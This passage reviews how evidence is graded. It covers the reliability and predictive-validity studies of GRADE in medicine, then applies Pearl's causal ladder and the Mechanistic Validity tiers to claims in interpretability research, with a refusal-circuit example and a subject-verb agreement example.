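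The certainty of the evidence and the strength of a recommendation are not fully independent. Panels typically make strong recommendations when certainty is moderate or high, and weak ones when it is low or very low. The certainty rating also depends on values, because someone has to set the minimal important difference (MID), for example by deciding how many deaths per 1,000 are important. Guyatt and colleagues allow review authors to leave this decision to the panel by using no effect as the threshold. But if the estimate is close to zero, review authors still need an MID to define "little or no difference".

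### Whether raters agree

Most steps in GRADE require judgement, so two careful people can reach different ratings. *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013) tested how often this happens among 10 students of health research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group. After two training exercises, each person rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE.

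On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of the first impressions was 0.31 among the students and 0.27 among the working group members. With GRADE, it rose to 0.66 and 0.72 respectively. Discussing the ratings in pairs to reach a consensus did not improve reliability.

The improvement is large, and the working group members' low starting figure shows that expertise alone doesn't produce agreement. However, everyone had already looked at the evidence before using GRADE on it, so some of the gain may have come from the second look. Members of the working group also ran the study, and the raters had recently been trained.

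Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans found lower agreement in a later study, *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (2015), for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which uses a slightly adapted version of GRADE. The 13 graders were professional reviewers, but 6 had used GRADE in no more than five reviews. Their reliability was 0.56 (confidence interval 0.40 to 0.68), which means that a little over half of the variation in grades came from differences between the bodies of evidence, and the rest from differences between graders. That is too much disagreement for a reader to put much weight on a one-level difference when only one person did the grading.

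### Whether grades predict stable estimates

Raters can agree on a rating that is wrong. A high rating implies that the estimate is close to the treatment's true effect, which researchers can rarely find out. They instead test whether highly rated estimates stay stable as new studies appear. This test is imperfect because an estimate can be stable and wrong if every trial has the same flaw.

Gartlehner and colleagues took 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had rated high, each with more than eight randomised trials. They reconstructed earlier stages of the evidence, for example by including only the first four or six trials. This produced 160 partial bodies of evidence, which graders rated without knowing the final results. An estimate counted as stable if it matched the final one in statistical significance and approximate size. They used three definitions of "approximate" and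 compared the results with what 208 producers and users of systematic reviews had said to expect.

The graders rated 17 of the partial bodies of evidence as high. Depending on the definition of stability, 71 to 76 percent of the estimates from these bodies stayed stable, compared with an expected 86 percent or more. That shortfall is only two or three estimates. The mismatch is more convincing at the lowest grade, which the agency calls "insufficient". By the strictest definition, 54 percent of the estimates at that grade stayed stable, although the people surveyed had expected at most 33 percent.

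Gartlehner and colleagues also measured how well the grades separated stable estimates from unstable ones. They paired every stable estimate with every unstable one and counted a pair as concordant if the stable estimate had the better grade:

$$C = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A value of 1 would mean perfect separation, and random grades would produce 0.5. The three definitions of stability gave values between 0.56 and 0.58.

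This is a poor result, but the choice of evidence probably made low grades look less useful as warnings than they are. The study included only bodies of evidence that eventually reached a high rating, so it left out treatments whose trials kept disagreeing or never became numerous enough. A low grade should be most useful in those cases. The final estimates also included the early trials, which made estimates at every grade more likely to count as stable.

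Djulbegovic and colleagues avoided the first problem by comparing original Cochrane reviews with their updates, whatever the final rating. In 207 pairs of reviews, the odds that a rating would change were 2.1 times higher for low or very low certainty than for moderate or high. This figure measures changes in the rating, not in the treatment's estimated effect. One additional trial can narrow a confidence interval enough to raise the rating while barely changing the estimate.

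Djulbegovic and colleagues calculated the ratio between the original and updated estimates in 192 pairs to find out whether the effects changed. In the 33 reviews whose rating rose from low or very low to moderate or high, the average ratio was 1.02, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.39. In the 16 whose rating fell from moderate or high to low or very low, the average was also 1.02, with an interval from 0.44 to 2.37. They concluded that GRADE could not distinguish trustworthy estimates from untrustworthy ones, and that methods for judging evidence urgently needed refinement.

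The data are too weak for such a strong conclusion. An interval from 0.44 to 2.37 is compatible with large changes in either direction. The average may also hide errors that cancel out, as with Cochrane's comparison of trials and observational studies, since imprecise studies would be expected to err in both directions. In 71 cases the update added only one trial, although the result was similar among updates that added more.

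Several of the same researchers reached a more favourable conclusion in 2024. In *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues examined 150 reviews of randomised trials whose updates had added data. They checked whether the estimated effect kept its direction and statistical significance after the update.

| Original certainty | Number of reviews | Same direction and significance after the update |
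|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High-certainty estimates also changed less, typically by a factor of 1.06, compared with 1.12 to 1.33 for the other ratings. This is decent evidence that a high rating is informative. The other three ratings hardly differ from one another, so a moderate rating gives a doctor little more reason than a very low one to expect an estimate to hold up. This may be partly because very imprecise studies can pass the test easily, since a result far from statistical significance will often stay non-significant after one more trial.

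The share of reviews whose estimates kept their direction and significance tracked the number of limitations recorded by the original reviewers more consistently than it tracked the ratings. It was 93 percent for reviews with no recorded limitations, 75 percent with one, 68 percent with two and 62 percent with three. Because these studies relied almost entirely on randomised trials, they provide little evidence about GRADE's largest distinction, the two-level gap between the starting ratings of randomised and non-randomised studies.

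### Criticisms and replies

*Assessing causality in epidemiology* (2020), which revisits Bradford Hill's considerations, notes the dispute over whether randomised trials should automatically start higher than observational studies. GRADE's main answer to critics is its set of reasons for rating evidence up, two of which closely resemble Hill's strength and biological gradient. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer could reach high certainty this way, although nobody has randomly assigned people to smoke. Using ROBINS-I is another answer, because it lets reviewers start both kinds of study at the same level.

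Another criticism is that GRADE adds up different kinds of problems. If high counts as 4 and very low as 1, evidence from randomised trials ends up at roughly $4-d$, where $d$ is the number of levels lost across the five domains. Djulbegovic and colleagues suggested in 2022 that this adding up might explain why the ratings did not track the size of effects. Two levels lost for imprecision produce the same low rating as one level lost for risk of bias and one for publication bias, although the imprecise estimate could be wrong in either direction and the other is probably too favourable. GRADE users normally publish their reasons beside the rating, but a reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell the two cases apart.

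Mercuri and Baigrie questioned in 2018 whether GRADE had enough empirical support for its ratings to be trusted. The 2024 results partly address this concern for high certainty, but not for the distinctions between the lower ratings. The GRADE group's own study of agreement also addresses it only partly, since people can apply a poor rule consistently.

The 2025 series partly answers Blunt's complaint that GRADE leaves out how much a treatment's effect varies between patients. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt 2025) tells users to consider whether the effects might differ between groups of patients when they write the question. They can then rate the evidence for each group separately. This works when doctors already suspect which characteristic matters, such as age or disease severity, but it does not help with Blunt's painkiller example if nobody knows what distinguishes the patients who respond.

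The GRADE group has responded most directly to complaints about complexity. Earlier guidance let users set separate thresholds for small, moderate and large effects. Guyatt and colleagues found that users struggled with these and gained little from them, so Core GRADE keeps only two thresholds, the minimal important difference (MID) and no effect. A simpler procedure should be easier to apply correctly, but it may not prevent deliberate or careless misuse. *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a letter to the BMJ about the Core GRADE series, complains that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed clinical studies. Rating down for risk of bias is supposed to prevent this, but it only works if raters look for the flaws and are willing to lower the rating when they find them.

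## Ranking claims on Pearl's causal ladder

GRADE rates bodies of studies, which most interpretability claims don't have. Rankings from within interpretability research grade experiments and hypotheses instead. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted evaluations of explanations into three kinds, from most to least demanding: tests with real users on the real task (such as doctors trying to catch a wrong diagnosis), tests with people on a simplified task, and scores on a formal proxy, such as the number of steps in a decision rule. Their ranking reflects how close a test is to practical use, not whether a claim about a network's internals is true.

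Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that unverified intuition was misleading researchers, who should state hypotheses that an experiment could disprove. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies their standard and rates the hypotheses in causal and mechanistic research as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. For example, the claim "this feature represents honesty" rules out very little until the researcher says what changing the feature should do and which results would count as failure.

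Joshi and colleagues proposed a more detailed scheme in a February 2026 position paper, which is in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They place both the evidence for a claim and its wording on Pearl's causal ladder, then check whether the wording is on a higher rung than the evidence.

### The three rungs

The ladder comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals.

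Association (rung 1) covers what people can learn by observing. Its formula is $P(Y \mid X=x)$, the probability of $Y$ among the cases where $X$ happens to equal $x$. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) gives the example of hospital data showing that patients in intensive care are more likely to die. This association does not imply that closing the intensive care unit would save them.

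Intervention (rung 2) concerns what happens to $Y$ when someone sets $X$ to $x$, overriding its usual causes, written $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$. In general, researchers cannot answer a rung 2 question from rung 1 data, however much they have, without assumptions about what causes what. A randomised trial lets them answer one by intervening.

Counterfactuals (rung 3) concern a case that has already happened. For example, a patient took a drug and recovered, and her doctor wonders whether she would have recovered without it. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) distinguishes counterfactuals, which are relative to something observed, from interventions, which are about populations.

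Even a perfect trial may not answer a counterfactual question, such as whether a patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Suppose that half of the patients recover with the drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, in which case she would have recovered anyway. But the results would be the same if the drug cured everyone who would have stayed ill and prevented the recovery of everyone else, in which case the drug caused her recovery.

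To answer the question, the doctor would need a structural causal model, which has an equation for how each variable comes about:

$$v_i = f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i, u_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}_i$ are the direct causes of $v_i$, and $u_i$ is everything unobserved that affects it. Pearl's procedure is to infer the $u_i$ from the observed case, change $X$, and recompute the outcome with the same $u_i$. This is very hard to do for a patient, because nobody can measure everything about her that affects her recovery.

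### A refusal claim on each rung

Joshi and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. Let $h$ be the activations at one layer, and let $y$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. A tilde marks activations that a researcher has put in place of the originals.

| Rung | Formula | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$ | Refusal can be predicted from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
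| 2. Intervention | $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ compared with $p(y)$ | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
| 3. Counterfactual | $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0)$ for an observed prompt $x_0$ | On this run, the change would have caused a refusal | The same is true of other prompts |

A probe that predicts refusals provides rung 1 evidence. The probe might work only because the layer encodes rude wording and harmful requests tend to be rude, even if the model's refusals depend on something else. If researchers add a direction to the activations and the refusal rate rises from 10 to 80 percent, they have rung 2 evidence that the direction can produce refusals. For rung 3, Joshi and colleagues consider a single jailbreak, a prompt that got the model to comply with a request it would normally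 refuse, and ask which change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt.

Evidence on one rung doesn't justify a claim on the rung above, but not every study needs to aim for rung 3. A company that only wants to predict refusals can use a probe, and researchers who judge interpretability by its usefulness may be satisfied with a steering direction that works.

### Methods, verbs and the gap score

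To apply the ladder to published papers, Joshi and colleagues wrote a codebook that assigns rungs to methods and to wording. These are some of its entries:

| Rung | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probes, records of which inputs activate a feature, attention maps | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| 2 | Ablation, activation patching, steering, edits to the model's weights | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
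| 3 | Causal scrubbing, necessity tests, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores", "the circuit" |

Each claim then gets a gap score:

$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\ \text{claim rung} - \text{method rung})$$

If researchers train a probe for part of speech and conclude that the model "encodes" part of speech, the gap is 3 − 1 = 2. If they use activation patching and claim to have found "the circuit", the gap is 1. If they ablate an attention head and report that accuracy fell, the gap is 0. The gap is also 0 for a paper that understates its evidence.

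"Encodes" ranks high because Joshi and colleagues take it to mean that the model has an internal variable for the concept and computes with it. Steering alone can't establish this, partly because the steering direction may mix several concepts. "The circuit" also ranks high because it suggests that there is only one.

Many researchers use "encodes" more loosely, to mean that a probe can read the property, and the paper's own closing checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. A probing study that uses the word therefore has a gap of two rungs under the codebook and none under the checklist. Interchange interventions, in which researchers swap part of the activations between two inputs and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts, are also on rung 2 in the codebook but rung 3 in the checklist. Anyone grading papers with this scheme would have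 to resolve both inconsistencies first.

Joshi and colleagues name two papers whose wording matches their evidence. Chaudhary and Geiger reported in 2024 that SAEs "struggle to reach baseline" in a test of factual knowledge, and Kramár and others reported in 2026 that some monitoring probes "fail to generalise". Both phrases describe how well a tool performed, not what happens inside the model.

### The pilot study

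Joshi and colleagues applied the codebook to 186 claims from 50 papers, published between 2021 and 2026 at major conferences, at workshops or as preprints. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, read the papers, picked out the claims and assigned the rungs. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 had a gap (53.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 44 to 63 percent). The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for 23. Gaps were about as common in the body of the papers as in the abstracts, so the lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain them.

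In 12 cases, the only evidence of a gap was a conventional verb or a phrase like "the circuit", which may just name the circuit the researchers found. Counting these cases as having no gap lowers the rate to 47.0 percent.

Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 0.64 across 16 papers. The average was 0.50 for three papers on where models store facts, 0.45 for five on benchmarks, 0.35 for seven on practical applications and 0.47 for the other 19. The groups are too small to conclude much from the differences, although a lower rate for applications would make sense if engineers write about whether a monitor works and not about the mechanism.

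The overall rate depends heavily on where the codebook puts a few common words. Opus placed 36 of the claims' methods on rung 1, 150 on rung 2, and none on rung 3. Every claim with rung 3 wording therefore had a gap, which must account for at least 86 of the 99 gaps. If the codebook put "encodes" and "the circuit" one rung lower, the rate would fall sharply without any change in the evidence.

Seven language models, including Opus again but this time with a fixed prompt, then classified the same claims separately. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the method rung and 0.56 for the claim rung, so only the method rung exceeded 0.6, the threshold they had set beforehand for substantial agreement. One would expect this difference, since it is fairly easy to see whether a paper used ablation but much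 harder to decide how strong a claim "controls" is.

The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4 percent for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6 percent for Mistral Large. Opus's share was 41.9 percent on the second run, 11.6 percentage points lower than in the original coding, when it could look up papers and people oversaw its work. That drop is larger than the effect of the stricter reading, so Joshi and colleagues' "robust" range of 47 to 54 percent is too narrow. The data support the looser statement that somewhere between a third and two-thirds of the claims have wording that someone could read as too strong.

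People did little of the coding. They defined the rungs, reviewed the reasoning for five example papers and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers, which found that 84 percent of the claims needed no correction. Most of the errors concerned where in the paper a claim appeared, but two were mistakes about the method. People also judged about 25 claims from the example papers, but the paper doesn't report how often the models agreed with them. Agreement between models can't replace that figure, because the models learned from much of the same text and may share misreadings.

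Joshi and colleagues warn readers not to cite the gap rate as evidence that interpretability findings are unreliable. The score measures what a reader could take from the wording, and hedges such as "may encode" don't lower it. One of their anonymous examples is a paper that claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. Some of its claims were two rungs above the evidence, yet several groups had replicated its findings.

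### Why a high rung does not settle a claim

A rung describes the kind of question an experiment addresses, but not whether the experiment has narrowed the answers down to one. When it has, statisticians call the quantity identifiable, meaning that every explanation that fits the evidence gives it the same value. Explanations that fit the evidence equally well form an equivalence class.

Suppose a model refuses whenever component A or component B is active, and both are active on harmful requests. Switching A on during a harmless request makes the model refuse, so A is sufficient. Switching A off during a harmful request changes nothing, because B is still active, so A isn't necessary. A researcher who only switched A on might report finding the refusal mechanism. The experiment would be on rung 2, but it couldn't distinguish between a model that relies on A, one that relies on B but can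 also be made to refuse by activating A, and one that uses both.

Joshi and colleagues accordingly treat activation patching as evidence that a set of components $S$ is sufficient, on average, to change the output. They put necessity on rung 3 and define it for a single prompt:

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

In words, setting $S$ to zero would have changed what the model did with prompt $x_0$. *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, from the five-tier scheme Mechanistic Validity, also puts patching on rung 2. It counts patching as evidence that leans towards necessity, but its formula copies activations from a normal run into a corrupted one, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

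Several different explanations can pass the usual tests perfectly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found different circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Different algorithms also passed every interchange intervention, and one algorithm could match several parts of the activations equally well. These results don't show how often this matters in large models. In practice, test results are seldom perfect. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in behaviour.

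The same problem affects SAEs, whose features are rung 1 evidence. If accurate rebuilding of the activations were an SAE's only goal, any invertible matrix $A$ would turn its features $z$ and dictionary $D$ into another solution that was just as good:

$$b + (DA^{-1})(Az) = b + Dz$$

The new features $Az$ are mixtures of the old ones, so a feature that seemed to mean "speech" could become part speech and part music. An SAE is also trained to have few features active at once, which rules out many of these mixtures, but different sparse dictionaries can still score about equally well.

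More varied data can help distinguish between competing explanations. If every negative text in a collection is a restaurant review and every positive one is a film review, no method can tell from these texts whether a feature tracks sentiment or topic. Adding some negative film reviews would separate the two. Joshi and colleagues see a practical benefit in thinking about identifiability this way, because researchers who know which assumption their claim needs can check it before relying on the result. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* argues that researchers should also state the assumption in their papers.

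### Whether causal scrubbing belongs on rung 3

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method for testing a hypothesis about what each part of a network does. The codebook puts causal scrubbing on rung 3. If the hypothesis is that one component only passes on whether the subject of a sentence is plural, then its activation on "the dogs" should be interchangeable with its activation on "the cars". Researchers make every replacement that the hypothesis allows throughout the network and check whether its behaviour stays the same.

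If $f$ measures the behaviour and $x' \sim x$ means that the hypothesis treats $x'$ as equivalent to $x$, a simple version of the test for one component is

$$E_{x}\,E_{x' \sim x}\big[f(x;\ do(h := h(x')))\big] \approx E_{x}\big[f(x)\big]$$

Both sides are averages over many inputs, and rung 2 concerns such averages. Joshi and colleagues explain that interchange interventions don't reach rung 3 because they test a pattern across pairs of inputs, without holding fixed the background conditions of one observed case. The same argument applies to causal scrubbing, which they list elsewhere in the paper among the methods that provide rung 2 evidence.

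The average can also hide errors on individual prompts. *interpretability science*, a post on a personal website, warns that effects can cancel out in the single score that causal scrubbing produces. If scrubbing raises the model's score for the right answer by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average stays the same even though the hypothesis is wrong about every prompt. Researchers would notice this only if they compared the results prompt by prompt.

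Causal scrubbing is still a much harder test to pass than most ablations, because it also checks what the hypothesis leaves out. The ladder doesn't capture this difference within rung 2, where testing a whole hypothesis on thousands of inputs ranks no higher than ablating one attention head on ten. Moving causal scrubbing down to rung 2 would be correct but make the ranking less informative. It would not affect the pilot's main result, since none of the sampled claims had a method on rung 3.

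### Which counterfactuals are out of reach

Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims about language models as "largely unverifiable". Such claims are hard to verify in medicine because nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. But a researcher can run the same prompt through a network twice, once normally and once with edited activations. The prompt and the weights determine every activation, so the network is its own structural causal model, and the researcher doesn't have to infer anything unobserved. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe the low-level details of such systems as "known, but opaque".

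In one of the paper's examples of a counterfactual, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and Joshi and colleagues ask what it would have output if layer 5 had held the activations from "The Colosseum is in". A researcher can copy those activations in and measure the new probabilities. The network itself supplies the structural model that a true counterfactual requires, although Joshi and colleagues object that patching lacks one. Their formula for necessity is just as easy to check for any given prompt, because it takes only two runs.

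Counterfactuals about sampled text are harder because chatbots usually pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a second run would involve new random choices. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) treats this randomness as noise added to each token's score, with the highest-scoring token chosen. The method infers noise that could have produced the original text, then reuses it in the edited model. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 60 percent of the time, and 40 percent of the time after an edit. If the original model refused on a particular occasion, a fresh run of the edited model would refuse with probability 0.40. With the same noise and a choice between just two tokens, that probability would be 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. This result depends on a model of the noise, but a researcher who saved the original random numbers could reuse them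 instead of inferring the noise.

Other counterfactuals are hard because their wording is vague. Someone may ask whether the model would have refused a prompt "without" a feature. Suppose the feature's value on that prompt is 3, its average over all prompts is 2, and the model refuses whenever the value is above 1.5. Setting the feature to zero stops the refusal, while setting it to its average does not. Each result is exact, but the researcher has to decide which edit counts as removing the feature.

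The difficulty is greater when the question is about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had represented the user as a doctor. No single number in the network encodes that concept, and different edits that seem to introduce it may lead to different answers. The researcher needs to know which activations correspond to the concept, which is the identifiability problem again.

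In practice, researchers can't show that a circuit is unique, because there are too many alternatives to test. Even a model with only 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs of heads and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets of heads. Researchers can rule out only the likeliest alternatives.

Predicting behaviour on new prompts is a separate problem from answering counterfactuals about an observed one. A different version of the paper's abstract, also on ICML's website, describes counterfactuals as "predictions of behaviour on unseen examples", which conflicts with the refusal example, where rung 3 evidence covers only one observed prompt. Researchers can test predictions on new prompts, but a steering direction that works on a thousand of them may still fail on a new jailbreak.

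A claim that a feature "represents" honesty could involve any of these counterfactuals, and labeling the claim rung 3 doesn't specify which. Rerunning a few prompts with the feature changed takes little effort, so a grader can fairly give a lower grade to a paper that doesn't do it. The paper would also have to explain which edits count as removing honesty, and show that the result holds for more than one of them and on prompts that weren't used to find the feature.

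## The Mechanistic Validity tiers

Mechanistic Validity grades claims that a specific component performs a specific computation in a specific model. It grades each claim on all the evidence for it, whereas Pearl's ladder sorts experiments by the kind of question they can answer. It borrows more openly from GRADE and Bradford Hill than other interpretability proposals do.

Mechanistic Validity is an unreviewed website dated 16 May 2026. It names no author and appears to have no accompanying paper or later version, but its makers refer to their own experiments on how GPT-2 Small makes verbs agree with subjects. The field has not settled on their scheme or any other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent challenge and proposes five dimensions of its own, including stability and human interpretability.

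### The five types of validity

A claim about a circuit can fail in several unrelated ways, and each failure needs a different remedy. Mechanistic Validity therefore sorts its 27 criteria into five types of validity. It adapts four of them from a tradition in experimental design that goes back to Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell's 1979 work, and adds a fifth, interpretive validity, for interpretability research.

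| Type | What it covers | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Whether the thing the claim names is a coherent concept | Falsifiability, structural plausibility, task specificity, minimality, convergent validity |
| Measurement | Whether the measuring instrument is trustworthy | Reliability, invariance, baseline separation, sensitivity, calibration, construct coverage |
| Internal | Whether the experiments show that the component does the computation | Necessity, sufficiency, specificity, consistency, confound control |
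| External | Whether the effect holds beyond the conditions of the experiment | Intervention reach, graded response, selectivity, effect magnitude, robustness, cross-architecture generalisation |
| Interpretive | Whether the explanation goes further than the evidence | Level declaration, level-evidence match, narrative coherence, alternative exclusion, scope honesty |

Construct validity comes first because nobody can test a claim about a poorly defined concept. For example, researchers have looked for circuits that produce gender bias. If the same components also supply legitimate knowledge about gender, such as which pronoun goes with "queen", better ablations won't help, and the researchers need a clearer definition of gender bias.

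Measurement validity comes before any causal conclusion. For example, the score in an interchange intervention is the share of swaps that succeed, and it can be high merely because the researchers used a very flexible method to locate the variable they swap. Under *Measurement Validity*, Mechanistic Validity cites a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that an unrestricted non-linear method can produce a nearly perfect score on an untrained network. It therefore requires researchers to run the same test on random vectors and on an untrained copy of the network.

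Interpretive validity is the last tier. Suppose that ablating an attention head stops a model from copying names. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity*, this result supports the claim that the head matters, but not the claim that it performs the copying step of a particular algorithm. To support the second claim, researchers have to state the algorithm as a causal model and test it with interchange interventions. Joshi and colleagues' gap score is a similar check.

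### One claim, tier by tier

Suppose researchers claim that a small language model uses eight attention heads to determine whether the subject of a sentence is plural, so that it continues "the dogs" with "are" rather than "is". The claim and all its numbers are invented, but the conditions it has to meet come from the website.

A claim reaches **Proposed**, the lowest tier, when it has a defined subject, a prediction that could fail and at least one measurement. The researchers name the eight heads, predict that removing them will make the model confuse "is" with "are", and train a probe on the heads' outputs that tells singular from plural subjects with 93 percent accuracy. They haven't yet intervened on the model.

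**Causally suggestive.** Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* requires evidence of necessity, an effect that is large in absolute terms, and a statement of the level at which the claim applies. If $f$ is the model's score for the behaviour, Mechanistic Validity's *Internal Validity* defines necessity as

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{f - f_{\text{ablated}}}{f}$$

The full model scores the right verb 4 units above the wrong one. When the researchers replace the eight heads' outputs with their averages, the lead falls to 1 unit, so necessity is 0.75. Replacing eight random heads lowers the lead only to 3.9, a necessity of 0.025. The claim passes because the circuit's necessity is above the 0.10 threshold and the random heads' necessity is below 0.05. The researchers state that their claim covers which components matter, but not yet the algorithm.

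**Mechanistically supported.** Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* adds sufficiency, specificity, consistency and reliability to the previous tier's requirements. To test sufficiency, the researchers ablate everything except the eight heads. The lead is still 3.2 units, or 80 percent of the original, which is above the 70 percent threshold. They must name the kind of ablation in their claim.

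To test specificity, the researchers check whether the heads matter less for a related task. Ablating the heads reduces the model's preference for the right pronoun ("he" or "she") by only 15 percent, so the heads are 5 times as necessary for verbs (0.75/0.15). An unrelated task such as arithmetic would be too easy a comparison. They also repeat the experiment with new sentence templates and a second kind of ablation, show that the measurements are stable, and compare their result with a published result for the same task and model.

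**Triangulated.** A claim reaches the fourth tier when methods that rest on different assumptions lead to the same mechanism. Two kinds of ablation don't count, because a fault in one is likely to affect the other. The researchers therefore examine the model's weights without running it, and pick out seven heads whose weights are suited to carrying information about plurals. Six of these are among the original eight. The Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either, is

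$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{6}{9} \approx 0.67$$

This exceeds the website's threshold of 0.5. The six shared heads form a "robust core", and the claim is safer for them than for the other three. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4* also requires the mechanism to appear on two new sets of prompts or in two sizes of the model. In addition, it requires at least three separately testable predictions, two of them confirmed by different methods.

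Real circuits can fail this test badly. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity* reports that two searches for the subject-verb circuit in GPT-2 Small, one based on weights and the other on attribution patching, gave results with a Jaccard similarity near 0. It presents this disagreement as a main finding and offers three possible explanations: one method may be faulty, the two may detect different real properties, or "the subject-verb circuit" may not be one definite thing.

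**Validated (within scope).** For the top tier, Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* requires researchers to explain what each component does, confirm a new quantitative prediction they stated beforehand, and test where the mechanism stops working. All five types of validity also have to pass. In the example, the researchers might predict that each noun placed between the subject and the verb will reduce the right verb's lead by 0.8 units. "The dogs near the car" should then give a lead of 3.2 units, and with five such nouns the lead should disappear. If both results hold and the other requirements are met, the researchers can claim to understand the mechanism for this model and for sentences with up to four nouns in between.

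At every tier, Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* requires a verdict to state the component, the behaviour, the model and task, the tier and the level of description. A partial verdict must also list the types of validity that nobody has addressed, so that readers don't mistake a strong causal result for a general one.

### The weakest type and the verdicts outside the order

The five types do not average out. If $c_k$ is the highest tier that the evidence on validity type $k$ allows, the highest tier the claim can reach is

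$$T_{\max} = \min(c_1, c_2, c_3, c_4, c_5)$$

Mechanistic Validity specifies only one of these ceilings: unreliable measurement keeps a claim at Proposed. If the lead of 4 units in the example varied greatly between batches of sentences, the claim would drop to the bottom tier no matter how many methods agreed. The rule makes sense for measurement, because every later result depends on it, but is harder to apply to the other types without knowing their ceilings.

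Two verdicts, Underdetermined and Disconfirmed, have no place in the order. Underdetermined applies when the evidence $E$ is about equally likely under two competing explanations:

$$P(E \mid H_1) \approx P(E \mid H_2)$$

Suppose the researchers had tested only short phrases such as "the dogs". The heads might carry the number of the subject or of the nearest noun. Both explanations predict "are", so a reader could favor one only on the basis of prior beliefs. Testing "the dogs near the car" would distinguish the two explanations, because the subject is plural and the nearest noun is singular.

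Disconfirmed applies when a prediction fails, the result is an artefact of the method, or the concept proves unsound. If the heads carried the number of "car", the claim about subjects would be Disconfirmed. The website keeps this verdict off the scale because researchers have learned something from a refuted claim, while a Proposed claim has not yet been tested causally.

### What the tiers take from GRADE

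Mechanistic Validity credits GRADE with showing that tiers with stated conditions for moving between them are more useful than a continuous score. A score of 0.73 would suggest more precision than the evidence has, and it would hide whether a second method had confirmed the result. The paper therefore gives reasons for moving a claim down as well as up. A Mechanistically supported claim drops to Causally suggestive if the ablation damages unrelated tasks just as much, or if the circuit recovers too little of the behaviour under a more suitable kind of ablation. Readers can then judge the reason for the downgrade, as they can when a GRADE rating is lowered for imprecision.

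GRADE users consider the same five domains whatever the current rating, and a very large effect can raise that rating. Mechanistic Validity instead gives each step its own list of conditions. A claim has to meet all of them, so excellent evidence for one cannot compensate for missing evidence for another.

Mechanistic Validity also leaves out GRADE's starting point, a systematic review. It has no procedure for pooling papers that report different recovery figures for the same circuit. A single paper could in principle reach Triangulated, because the minimum evidence includes a second method but not a second research group. Hill's consistency criterion does include different research groups. The website lists publication bias among GRADE's reasons for rating down, but none of its 27 criteria covers unpublished failed experiments.

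Mechanistic Validity also omits the separate process for recommendations. Each verdict includes a "primary gap", the evidence that would lift the claim to the next tier, which helps a researcher plan an experiment. A hospital choosing a monitoring tool also needs to know what happens if the claim is wrong and how the tool compares with the alternatives, and the verdict doesn't cover either.

The tiers follow Hill more loosely. The website acknowledges that he never meant his nine considerations as a checklist, and it presents the tiers as a way to apply his overall judgement. But Hill thought none of the nine was indispensable, whereas the tiers require evidence of specificity for any claim above the second tier.

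### Conflicts within the website

The scheme's pages conflict, most basically over the order of the tiers. The definitions used above place Triangulated fourth and Mechanistically supported third, but a table in Mechanistic Validity that links tiers to types of validity reverses them. There, Triangulated requires four of the internal criteria and some external evidence, and Mechanistically supported requires construct, internal, external and measurement validity in full. The table labels its tiers A, B, D, E and F, so it may be left over from an earlier version.

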